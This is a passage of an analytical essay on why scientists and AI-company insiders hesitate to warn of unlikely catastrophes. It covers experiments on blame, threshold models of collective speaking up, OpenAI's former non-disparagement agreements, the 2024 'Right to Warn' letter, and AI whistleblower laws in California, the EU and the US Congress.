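Unwritten rules can also prevent dangerous work, but nobody has the authority to interpret them. One interviewee said that "every microbiologist knows not to make a more virulent pathogen." Less than a decade later, Fouchier and Kawaoka altered bird flu so that it spread between ferrets. A virus that spreads more easily is not necessarily more virulent, so they may not have broken the rule as stated.

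This evidence bears on warnings only indirectly, because Kempner and her colleagues asked about research that people avoided, not dangers that they kept quiet about. The examples were mostly topics such as race, sex and drugs. They chose controversial fields and interviewed only one computer scientist. They had first planned a survey, but in trial interviews few researchers could easily recall deciding against a line of research. If researchers have so little insight into the work they avoid, they may be no better at explaining why they keep quiet about dangers, which would also weaken Hyams and Nathan's evidence.

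Watching scientists at work avoids part of this problem. For *Mind the Gap*, Smith-Doerr and Vardi (2015) observed three groups of chemical scientists in universities and industry. Hyams and Nathan cite this study for "purposive decoupling," in which scientists distance themselves from ethics rules and training, often by joking about them. A laboratory can obey a rule on paper while its members let one another know that they do not take it seriously, and a newcomer with a sincere worry may conclude that raising it would be embarrassing. However, the chemists were joking about what they regarded as ethics policy, not about safeguards against a global disaster.

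### Erring on the side of least drama

Even scientists who speak publicly about a danger may understate it. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama." They collected comparisons of past forecasts with later measurements. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. Between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice also shrank much faster than the models had predicted. Temperatures have mostly stayed close to the forecasts, though the panel's first report overestimated the warming.

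Political attacks could explain some of this caution. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was unusually warm and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell." In 2011, a hole comparable to some of those over Antarctica formed in the Arctic.

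Brysse and colleagues think that scientists' professional values also discourage warnings. Scientists prize restraint and distrust emotion, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. Many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic, although no industry or political party had a stake in the answer. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that many of the climate panel's published scenarios were milder than scientists' best guesses. Brysse and colleagues also suggest that scientists may judge women who sound alarmed more harshly than men who do, but they leave this for others to test.

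They present their explanation as a hypothesis based on a small number of comparisons, and they acknowledge that each underestimate may have had several causes. The panel's consensus process could also remove extreme forecasts even if its members had no distaste for drama.

It is uncertain whether this habit of restraint carries over to people judging their own technology. A climate scientist's warning does not threaten her own research, and critics even accuse the field of exaggerating the danger to win grants. A virologist who warns about her own experiments, however, puts her grants at risk, so both her interests and her profession's restraint would encourage her to play the danger down. The physicists who reviewed Brookhaven's collider leaned towards reassurance in their first report, but the biologists of 1974 overestimated the danger of recombinant DNA, by Berg's own later account.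 In commercial AI, a dramatic claim about what a product may one day do can attract investors, so restraint may be weaker there than in a university department.

Estimates of the chance of extinction can't be checked against measurements the way climate forecasts can be checked against tide gauges. The closest available test for AI is to check forecasts of its abilities. In 2021, forecasters expected AI to take over a decade longer than it did to reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This fits a bias against dramatic predictions, but people who underestimate what a system can do don't necessarily underestimate the harm it may cause.

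Brysse and colleagues suspect the bias toward understatement is stronger when scientists write an assessment together than when they work alone. If that is true of AI researchers, a report they sign as a group will tend to sound calmer than their individual answers to an anonymous survey.

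## Experiments on willingness to warn

Unlike interviews, experiments do not rely on people's own explanations for their silence. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies of willingness to warn with 5,342 people. They concluded that people hesitate to warn of an unlikely disaster because they expect to look alarmist and be blamed for wasted money if it does not happen.

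### Who would sign a warning

In the study closest to an insider's choice, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risk who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. Without a vaccine the virus would kill millions, but if it never appeared the money would be wasted. The researchers told half of the participants that their names would become public and the other half that they would stay anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to warn was 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame was higher in the public group, at 4.12 against 2.90.

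Caviola and colleagues assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. This made the comparison cleaner but removed the main drawback of anonymity. Officials cannot check whether an anonymous writer is an expert, so her letter would probably get less attention than one from a named virologist.

Another 539 Americans imagined that they were about to warn of a storm. Some read that it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others that it had a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected deaths are almost the same, at 1,000,000 and 990,000. Participants would warn under their own names unless they gave up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous. Average willingness to pay was 3.67 for the unlikely storm and 3.24 for the likely one, and average fear of blame was 4.39 for the unlikely storm and 3.65 for the likely one. But the storms differed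 in size as well as probability, so some participants may have feared ridicule for predicting 100 million deaths more than blame for being wrong.

The 381 people in China who answered the same questions in Mandarin were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whichever storm they had read about. The researchers suggest that people in a more collectivist culture may care more about what others think. Fear of the authorities would also explain the answers. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for telling colleagues about a new virus that turned out to be the cause of COVID-19.

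The researchers then studied people who make public decisions. They asked 498 elected local officials in the United States to imagine being the only person who knew of a threat to their town's revenue, either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. The officials would warn the public in a newspaper article, and they rated on a five-point scale whether they would rather sign it or stay anonymous. The average was 3.87 for the unlikely loss and 4.14 for the likely one. Since the officials favoured anonymity more when the loss was unlikely, a higher number must mean a stronger preference for signing. Even the officials given the unlikely loss therefore leaned towards signing.

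Another study surveyed insiders in the strict sense, 500 AI researchers who had all published at leading machine learning conferences. They imagined warning society and the government about two risks from advanced AI over the next five years, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but only moderately severe. Although the two risks were equally important to prepare for, the researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of the unlikely one (3.56 versus 2.96). In surveys, the median AI researcher has put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at about 5%. Many who share that view would therefore have to give the kind of warning they most fear being criticized for.

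### How much the answers prove

The differences are modest. In the virus study, anonymity raised willingness by 0.69 on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 11% of the range. Average willingness was above the midpoint of 4 even among people who would have to give their names. The statistical tests show that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with several hundred participants this is easy to show even for a small gap. If real experts were as willing to speak as these participants, public warnings would probably be more common than they have been.

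Participants in the experiments only imagined warning people. They did not risk a grant or a job, so they may have overstated their courage. A real employer's anger could make the gap between public and anonymous warnings much wider than it was in the experiment. A real threat could also narrow the gap, because an expert who truly believed that millions of people might die would feel that more strongly than someone filling in an online form, and she might think less about her reputation.

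The studies also measured different things. Participants who read about the virus said whether they would warn. Those in the storm and revenue studies were going to warn anyway and chose only whether to attach their names. The AI researchers rated their fear of criticism, but a researcher can fear criticism and still speak, as Joy did. So the AI study is good evidence that insiders believe improbable warnings are penalized, but only indirect evidence that the penalty keeps them quiet.

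### Outcome bias

Participants who feared blame had reason to, because Caviola and colleagues found that people considered the same decision to warn less justifiable if the danger did not materialise than if it did. Judges and lawyers also showed this outcome bias, although their work often requires them to decide whether someone acted reasonably given what that person knew at the time.

If a listener does not know what evidence a warner had, the absence of a disaster is a small reason to think the evidence was weak. Judging the warning by its outcome becomes a bias when the listener already knows what the warner knew. In public disputes, this bias is hard to tell apart from the reasonable inference because few people read the technical case. Biologists who came to see Asilomar as a false alarm may have been right to worry less about recombinant DNA but unfair to the people who had called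 for caution.

### When speaking pays

A simple formula shows why outcome bias silences people who warn of unlikely events in particular. Let p be the chance that the event happens, G the credit that the warner gains if it does, and B the blame that she suffers if it does not. On average she gains from speaking only if

p × G > (1 − p) × B

which rearranges to

p > B / (G + B)

Society faces a different calculation. If the harm is H and a precaution that costs C would prevent all of it, the precaution is worthwhile when

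p × H > C

Nothing about the warner's reputation appears in society's formula, so the two conditions can point in opposite directions.

Suppose the imaginary virus would kill two million people. A 5% chance of this means 100,000 expected deaths, so the $10 billion vaccine costs $100,000 per expected life saved. American regulators routinely approve measures that cost millions of dollars per life. If a life is worth $10 million, the deaths would be a $20 trillion loss, and the vaccine is worth buying at any probability above 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

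Now suppose the expert would gain 10 units of credit if the virus appeared and lose 2 if it did not. She would benefit from warning only if the probability were above 2 / (10 + 2), or about 17%. At 5%, she would lose 1.4 units on average (0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 2). For any danger with a probability between one in 2,000 and one in six, society needs her warning, but she has a selfish reason to stay silent. To remove that reason at 5%, the credit would have to be at least 19 times the blame. Cutting the blame from 2 units to 0.5 would be just enough.

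The formula leaves out her conscience and the blame she could face for silence. Someone who cares about two million strangers has a further reason to speak, which may be why average willingness was above the midpoint even in public. If colleagues later discovered that she had known of the danger, she might lose as much as she would have gained by warning. With a penalty of 10 units for silence, the probability above which it is in her interest to speak falls from about 17% to 9%. The 2026 American rules on dangerous biology create such a penalty by threatening to withdraw federal funding from scientists who fail to report a danger.

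Warnings of extinction are an extreme case because no one would be left to give credit if they came true. G is then zero, and under the formula a selfish person would speak only if certain. People who warn of a danger may also get no credit when others heed them. If laboratories never build mirror bacteria, nobody will learn whether the 38 scientists who warned against them were right. Advocates of a vaccine can still be proved right, because the virus can appear anyway and show that the vaccine was needed.

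Blame may also grow with reputation. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) formally models advisers who recommend risky projects. In the model, a visible failure reveals more about a highly regarded adviser than a success does, so advisers become more cautious as their standing rises. Warning of an improbable event is similarly risky, because the warning will probably look like a failure. But senior people also have more protection, as Joy did, and the model does not account for this.

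### What made warning easier

Three of the experiments by Caviola and colleagues identified conditions that reduce the penalty. People were much more likely to warn of an unlikely, large-scale risk if others had already done so, since they would not take the blame alone. They were also more likely to warn when there was objective evidence, as with an approaching asteroid that anyone with a telescope can see, because they were not relying on their own judgement. Finally, people found a warner whose predicted disaster had not happened more trustworthy and less blameworthy if she had stated how likely it was.

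The condition about evidence fits the earlier episodes in physics and biology. Teller could raise the possibility that a bomb would ignite the air because colleagues could calculate the answer. The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria had never seen one, but they could publish 299 pages on how immune systems and viruses work. AI researchers who fear extinction have less evidence to offer because the danger would come from systems that do not exist yet, so listeners have to rely on the researchers' judgement.

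Caviola and colleagues propose official channels through which experts could warn anonymously. They also suggest that institutions routinely ask experts to list every risk they see, including unlikely ones, so that naming risks becomes part of the job. The experiments support anonymity, though participants faced only a hypothetical choice. Routine questioning is plausible, but the studies did not test it. A company that collected such lists would also still decide who could read them.

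### How one warning leads to another

If people are more willing to speak after others have, a single warning can have a large effect or none. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, used an imaginary riot to explain why. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will, which is the point where the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

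In a hypothetical laboratory, ten people privately fear the same danger, but each will speak only after a certain number of colleagues have. This threshold is 0 for the boldest, 1 for the next, and so on up to 9 for the most cautious. The boldest speaks, which is enough for the person with threshold 1, and those two are enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all ten have spoken, making it a complete warning cascade.

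If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the boldest person still speaks, but nobody else joins in because they are all waiting until at least two people have spoken.

| Thresholds of the ten people | Average | Number who speak |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The group in the bottom row is by far the most willing on average, but no one in it will go first. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the exact condition for a full cascade. For every number L from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than L people must have a threshold of L or below. The middle row fails the condition at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or below.

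Cascades can also stop halfway. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) describes a group of ten in which five people join and the rest never do, because the thresholds fall into two clusters with a gap between them. A field with a few outspoken people and a cautious majority could remain stalled like this for years.

Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes." His two crowds differed by only one person, but a newspaper would describe one as a crowd of radicals and the other as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them. For the same reason, we cannot infer how many of Joy's colleagues were worried from the fact that his essay set off no cascade.

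Granovetter also expected thresholds to depend on job security, so that teachers without tenure would need to see more colleagues on strike before joining. The same reasoning suggests that a retired professor is more likely than a young engineer to warn first. Objectors also count toward other people's thresholds only if those people hear of them, and General Groves's compartmentalization kept bomb scientists from learning what people in other laboratories thought.

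Real people don't follow their thresholds this strictly. Macy and Evtushenko gave each member of a simulated crowd a small chance of acting too early or failing to act when their threshold was met. In one version, a person whose threshold is ten percentage points above the current level of participation still has about a 12% chance of joining in any round. These small chances of error were enough to get stalled crowds moving, and they made outcomes easier to predict, especially in large groups. Someone who is angry or has had a bad day may therefore give a warning that no careful colleague would.

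Caviola and colleagues ran their own simulation, in which experts disagreed about how likely a danger was. Those who thought it very likely spoke first, which made it safer for the others to speak. Neither simulation used data on real warnings, and nobody has measured the thresholds of scientists in any of the fields this history covers. The best historical example of early warnings making later ones safer is the run of letters on recombinant DNA in 1973 and 1974. The joint letters that AI company staff have signed since 2023 may be another.

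A letter can also be designed to overcome a gap in people's thresholds. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) analyses a contract that keeps signatures secret until a fixed number of people have signed. If too few sign, the organiser destroys the list. In the stalled laboratory, a letter that became public at three signatures would attract the person with threshold 0 and both people with threshold 2. Once the three names were public, the person with threshold 3 would sign, and then all the rest.

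Cashman notes that an anonymous poll may reveal that half a laboratory is worried, but each worried person may still refuse to be one of the first to sign a letter. In his model, conditional letters work only if some people are committed to signing anyway, the target number of signatures is within reach, and signers trust whoever keeps the list. People may also sign in bad faith and repudiate the letter as soon as it appears. In his worked example, people join openly once an index of how favourable conditions are reaches 0.643, and the secret letter lowers that threshold only slightly, to 0.618.

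### Subjects that damage a reputation

A scientist who raises a false alarm gets the blame later, but taking some subjects seriously harms her reputation immediately. The philosopher Huw Price ran into this problem in 2012 while planning a Cambridge research centre on existential risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and others. Price remarked that some of the topics were seen as "a bit flakey." Rees agreed and said this was why the project was important.

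Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, uses cold fusion as his test case. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear reactions near room temperature, in palladium that had absorbed a heavy form of hydrogen. Many laboratories failed to repeat the result, and the subject became a well-known example of bad science. Price says it is in a "reputation trap," in which respectable scientists ignore new results because the subject is disreputable, and it remains disreputable partly because they stay away. Carl Gotzmer, the chief scientist at a US Navy laboratory, recalled that others had considered such work "a career ender."

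Price argues that scientists should investigate long shots when a wrong dismissal would have very bad consequences and a wasted investigation would use few resources. He suggested that a 5% chance of cold fusion being real would easily justify serious attention. Cold fusion promised clean energy and threatened no one, but Price thinks the same logic applies to dangers, because ignoring an island can kill hungry sailors just as hitting an iceberg can.

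In the warner's formula, this cost is a third quantity, R, which she pays whether or not the event happens:

p > (B + R) / (G + B)

With G at 10, B at 2 and R at 1, the probability at which speaking up becomes worthwhile rises from 17% to 25%. The larger effect comes before anyone decides whether to speak, because if nobody can study a danger without seeming eccentric, nobody finds out how likely it is, and fewer insiders see anything to warn about. The risk of seeming eccentric may be one reason hardly anyone had studied dangerous strangelets in detail before 1999.

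Cold fusion is an awkward example for Price, because the sceptics have mostly been right so far. He bet several of them that one of two inventors, Andrea Rossi or Robert Godes, would produce fairly convincing evidence of a working device within three years. In 2019 the three physicists judging the bet decided against him, and he conceded that there was evidence Rossi had been dishonest in his dealings with a backer. That same year, scientists on a $10 million project funded by Google reported that they had found no cold fusion.

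Price answers that he was defending the decision to look, and that Google's researchers had made the same argument for looking. His reply is consistent, since judging the search by its result would be outcome bias. But Google's search also shows that a determined funder could ignore the reputation trap. Reputation is also a quick way to filter claims, and scientists who examined every bold claim would have little time for anything else. Price accepts this use of reputation in ordinary science and objects to it only where the stakes are high. He recommends that scientists stop using words such as "crackpot," which insult a person without answering the argument.

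Price later turned to warnings about AI. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he criticises a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of extinction as "fearmongering." He argues that the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. His example of misplaced scorn is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at the company that made its boosters warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. "When do you want me to launch – next April?" a NASA manager asked. The shuttle exploded the next day, killing all seven people on board.

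One objection is that someone could then demand attention for any fantasy by making the imagined harm large enough, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the chances AI experts give are far from tiny, and that in general we have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. This reply works for AI, but as a general rule it makes reputation the filter again, because outsiders largely recognise experts by their reputation.

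### What false alarms cost

False alarms complicate the case for encouraging warnings. Carnation, a town in Washington State, has a siren to tell residents if a dam above them fails, and it sounded falsely eight times in four years. The first time, a crew working on the system set it off by accident, and it blared for more than 40 minutes while people believed they might drown. Nautilus reports that the alarms left residents with lingering stress and anxiety. These were technical faults, so they are weak evidence about experts who warn in good faith.

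False alarms also make people less likely to act on the next warning. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested this with forecasts of icy weather, rewarding good decisions with virtual money. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), participants who had received more false alarms trusted the advice less and made worse decisions. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did. The people who judged warners in the study by Caviola and colleagues also responded better to a stated probability.

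There is a statistical reason to respond this way. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* points out that a boy who accurately warns of a 5% chance of a wolf will usually see no wolf. The chance that 20 separate, accurate 5% warnings all come to nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Suppose a villager thinks the boy is equally likely to be accurate or to be imagining things, in which case no wolf will ever come. The villager should lower the chance that the boy is accurate from 50% to 49% after one false alarm, and to 26% after 20. If the boy had instead said that a wolf was 90% likely, one false alarm should lower the chance that he is accurate from 50% to 9%.

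Listeners can reasonably lose some trust in people whose warnings keep failing, but not most of it after one failed warning. Catastrophic warnings are rare and often undated, so few can be tested this way. A prediction that AI may one day end humanity, for example, can never be shown to be a false alarm. This protects the warner from blame, but the public cannot tell her from someone who is imagining the danger.

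*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a mathematical model of warnings in Britain's National Health Service, proposes that each hospital trust publish how it handled every report and what happened afterwards. If managers dismissed a concern as unfounded and patients later came to harm, the record would show it. The same system could work for laboratories that experiment with dangerous germs, because they have frequent small accidents. It would be less useful for warnings about extinction, but a published list of warnings with dates and probabilities would at least let people check the near-term predictions.

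Precautions take money and disrupt other work even when nobody panics. The vaccine in the virus study would have cost $10 billion, and the American suspension of dangerous biology research in 2025 also halted studies of tuberculosis. The people who bear these losses are often not the ones who would have been in danger, so they have reason to resent a warner even if her reasoning was sound. Caviola and colleagues argue that a society that handles unlikely disasters well will often seem, in hindsight, to have wasted its money. They are right, but so will a society that heeds too many poor warnings. Telling the two apart requires an estimate of the odds made beforehand, which is one more reason for warners to give one.

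## Contracts, laws and company reports

People who imagined warning of a virus or a storm had no real reputation at stake, but until May 2024, people who left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, could lose money for criticising it. Some could have lost millions of dollars.

### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that they earned in stages. Companies that want a promise from a departing employee usually offer extra severance pay for it, as one participant explained in a forum thread started by simeon_c. OpenAI offered nothing extra and required departing employees to sign such a promise to keep their vested equity, meaning the equity they had already earned.

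Some employees leaving OpenAI promised for the rest of their lives not to make disparaging statements meant to harm its reputation. They also promised to keep the terms secret, and accepted liability for any damages if they broke either promise. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then criticised the company, could lose all their vested equity, according to a Vox report quoted by Willison (2024). OpenAI had asked departing employees for such promises since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. A former employee replied to the post that the threat to equity applied only to people who worked at the company after 2019.

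Secrecy about the agreement made it unusually effective. Physicists under wartime secrecy at least knew that their colleagues were under the same rule, but many OpenAI employees did not know what they would have to sign when they left. When a former employee stayed silent, outsiders could not tell whether that person had no complaints or was barred from voicing them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He wrote in simeon_c's thread that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, though he was not yet sure what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention." He estimated that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

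### How the terms became public

The journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement in Vox on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it.

Piper then published leaked company documents, some with Altman's signature. One letter, signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, required leavers to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units, in a passage quoted by mhlakhani (2024). In two cases Vox examined, the papers expired after only seven days. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the documents as a sign that Altman did know. A signature is weaker evidence than that, since executives sign many papers they have not read closely, but the condition in Kwon's letter was clear to anyone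 who read it. Leavers had no way of knowing that the company would not carry out the threat.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. If it kept its word, Kokotajlo lost nothing, but he could not have known that when he refused. The company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and released former staff from it, unless the promise had been mutual, according to NBC Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a majority of past employees. In August a spokesperson told Press Herald (2024) that OpenAI had voided the provisions for all current and former employees.

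After OpenAI emailed former employees to release them from their agreements, one pointed out that the original agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both sides, so the email might have no legal force. Another wanted to announce his release, then noticed that he was still forbidden to say that the agreement had existed. He wrote to the company for permission and got it.

In July 2024 whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements with employees were illegally restrictive. American securities rules forbid companies to obstruct people from reporting possible violations to the SEC. Senator Chuck Grassley said that the agreements seemed to discourage employees from speaking up and from collecting the rewards for doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with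 employees*). Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman that he was concerned the agreements might stop staff from making legally protected reports to regulators.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had made non-disparagement agreements with some departing employees. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in July 2024 that the company was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

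### How many people the agreements silenced

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed non-disparagement agreements with the company, of whom only five had publicly reported their release. The figure comes from an incomplete list of former staff, not a list of signatures, and several people on it turned out never to have signed. The post therefore invited former staff who were free to speak to say so. As more of them did, the silence of those still bound would become more noticeable, without anyone having to break a promise.

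Even an exact count of signatures would not show how many people had something to say. Suppose all 500 signed and 38% of them, about 190, were as worried as the more worried AI researchers in the 2023 survey. Fewer than one in seven of those researchers signed that year's statement on extinction. At that rate, at most about 27 people would have warned of extinction without the agreements. OpenAI's staff were probably not typical, and some may have wanted to criticise the company for other reasons, so the real number could be much higher or lower.

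One former employee who did sign doubted that the clause had mattered much. She had gone to work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and she wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. But she and many other researchers had felt unable to criticise AI companies honestly outside a small circle. She gave three stronger reasons for this: ordinary confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over researchers and their friends, and a wish to be seen as a neutral expert. Even without a contract, a company can lose interest in joint research with a critic or make life harder for the critic's former colleagues.

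Her account is only one person's, and people who gave up the right to criticise may prefer to think they lost little by it. But it is consistent with what academics told interviewers, which was that unwritten limits affected them more than formal rules did.

### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's message to former staff, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed risks that ranged from misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction, and argued that as long as governments did not oversee the companies effectively, employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. They asked the companies for four commitments:

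1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. To set up a process through which staff can raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and which is verifiably anonymous.
3. To let staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets.
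4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth went furthest. The signatories wanted staff to be free to take concerns to the public until their company had an adequate anonymous process, and accepted that after that people should use the process first.

| | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 1 | 4 |
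| Former employees | 6 | 2 |

All four anonymous current employees worked at OpenAI. The only current employee to give a name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Thirteen self-selected signatories are a tiny and unusual sample, but the split suggests that current employment discourages people from signing by name more than past employment does. Two former OpenAI employees also withheld their names, even though the company had just promised not to enforce its non-disparagement clause. They may have distrusted the promise or feared something else, such as trouble with their next employer.

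The signatories made few specific accusations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one from Kokotajlo in the press coverage, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. The signatories said confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more. That could well be true, but people with nothing worse to reveal would have written much the same letter.

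### Why companies keep secrets

Some secrecy is reasonable. A company may spend a lot of money finding a better way to train models, and a rival could get it free from a departing engineer. Details of a security weakness could help someone steal a model. People who fear AI also have a reason to want technical methods kept secret, because a method that makes models more capable could speed up every company that learns it. One participant in the discussion of OpenAI's agreements supported contracts that stop the spread of such methods but opposed contracts that stop criticism.

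A confidentiality agreement covers information that the employer provided and leaves people free to discuss what they learned elsewhere. A non-disparagement agreement protects the employer's reputation and can forbid criticism based only on a newspaper article. The second kind is much harder to justify at a company whose product might endanger the public.

Confidentiality agreements probably prevent more warnings than non-disparagement clauses do. Employees agree to keep secret the inside knowledge that makes a warning valuable, such as the result of a failed safety test. OpenAI could therefore give up its non-disparagement clause and still keep most of its protection against damaging revelations. Vague wording also discourages people from speaking. Another participant in simeon_c's thread had met many people who were unsure what their agreements covered and so said almost nothing about the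 company.

Even if companies granted the four requests in the 2024 letter, a warning detailed enough to convince other experts might still show a rival how the model works. Insiders could avoid this by sending the details to a regulator with technical staff, but only if such a regulator exists and acts on what it learns.

### Dangers that break no law

The signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower protection "focus[es] on illegal activity." This protection works best for someone like a bookkeeper who finds that her employer is hiding losses, because the fraud has already happened, a statute forbids it, and an agency exists to investigate it.

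An engineer might think that her company's next model has a 5% chance of escaping human control. That model does not exist yet, and training it may be legal. A court deciding whether her fear was reasonable would find experts who put the chance near zero and others who put it above 50%. Whistleblower laws also tend to protect reports to officials rather than newspaper articles, and they usually help people only after an employer has punished them. Even if a court awards the engineer her lost pay years later, other companies in her industry may still be unwilling to hire her.

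Lawmakers can protect people who report dangers as well as those who report crimes. A 1989 law already protects American civil servants who reveal a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. But a warning about a machine that nobody has built may not be specific enough to qualify.

### The rules in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of experts convened by the state's governor, had recommended clear protection for whistleblowers the previous June. The EU's AI Act relies on an older directive that protects people who report breaches of EU law. The US Congress has not yet passed an equivalent federal law.

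| | California: SB 53 | European Union: AI Act and whistleblower directive | United States: AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | In force since 1 January 2026 | Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Pending in Congress since May 2025 |
| Threshold | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None for whistleblowers; the strictest duties presumptively cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | None based on computing power |
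| Who gets protection | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Actual breaches of the AI Act and ones that are very likely to occur | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, and failure to respond to a danger |

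Under California's SB 53, developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a warning of extinction easily qualifies on scale. It is less clear whether such a warning meets the requirement that the risk be "foreseeable and material", because the law does not specify whether a 5% chance counts.

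SB 53 solves part of the problem of dangers that break no law, because an employee it covers need not show that the company acted illegally. It also bans contracts that stop those employees from reporting such dangers to the authorities, which meets part of the first request in the 2024 letter. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If a covered employee shows in court that retaliation probably occurred, the company must prove that it had legitimate, independent reasons for its actions, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains.

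The weakness of California's AI whistleblower law is that it covers few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this to late amendments that narrowed who was eligible. In *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (Khalid, 2026), internet freedom advocates argue that the final text no longer protects whistleblowers effectively. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger that the safety team has missed may have no protection. The law also does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper, as staff who resigned in public in 2026 did.

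European law protects more people, and it lets them go public if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent or if officials fail to act in time. Their reports must still concern a breach of the law. But the AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of them. A company that ignores this risk may therefore already be breaking the law, even if a disaster is uncertain and years away. This is of limited help to most staff of the leading American companies, because a European court is unlikely to be able to restore a job in the United States.

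Grassley's federal bill would cover illegal acts and also a company's failure to respond to a danger to public safety. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judged in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what any AI legislation would look like.

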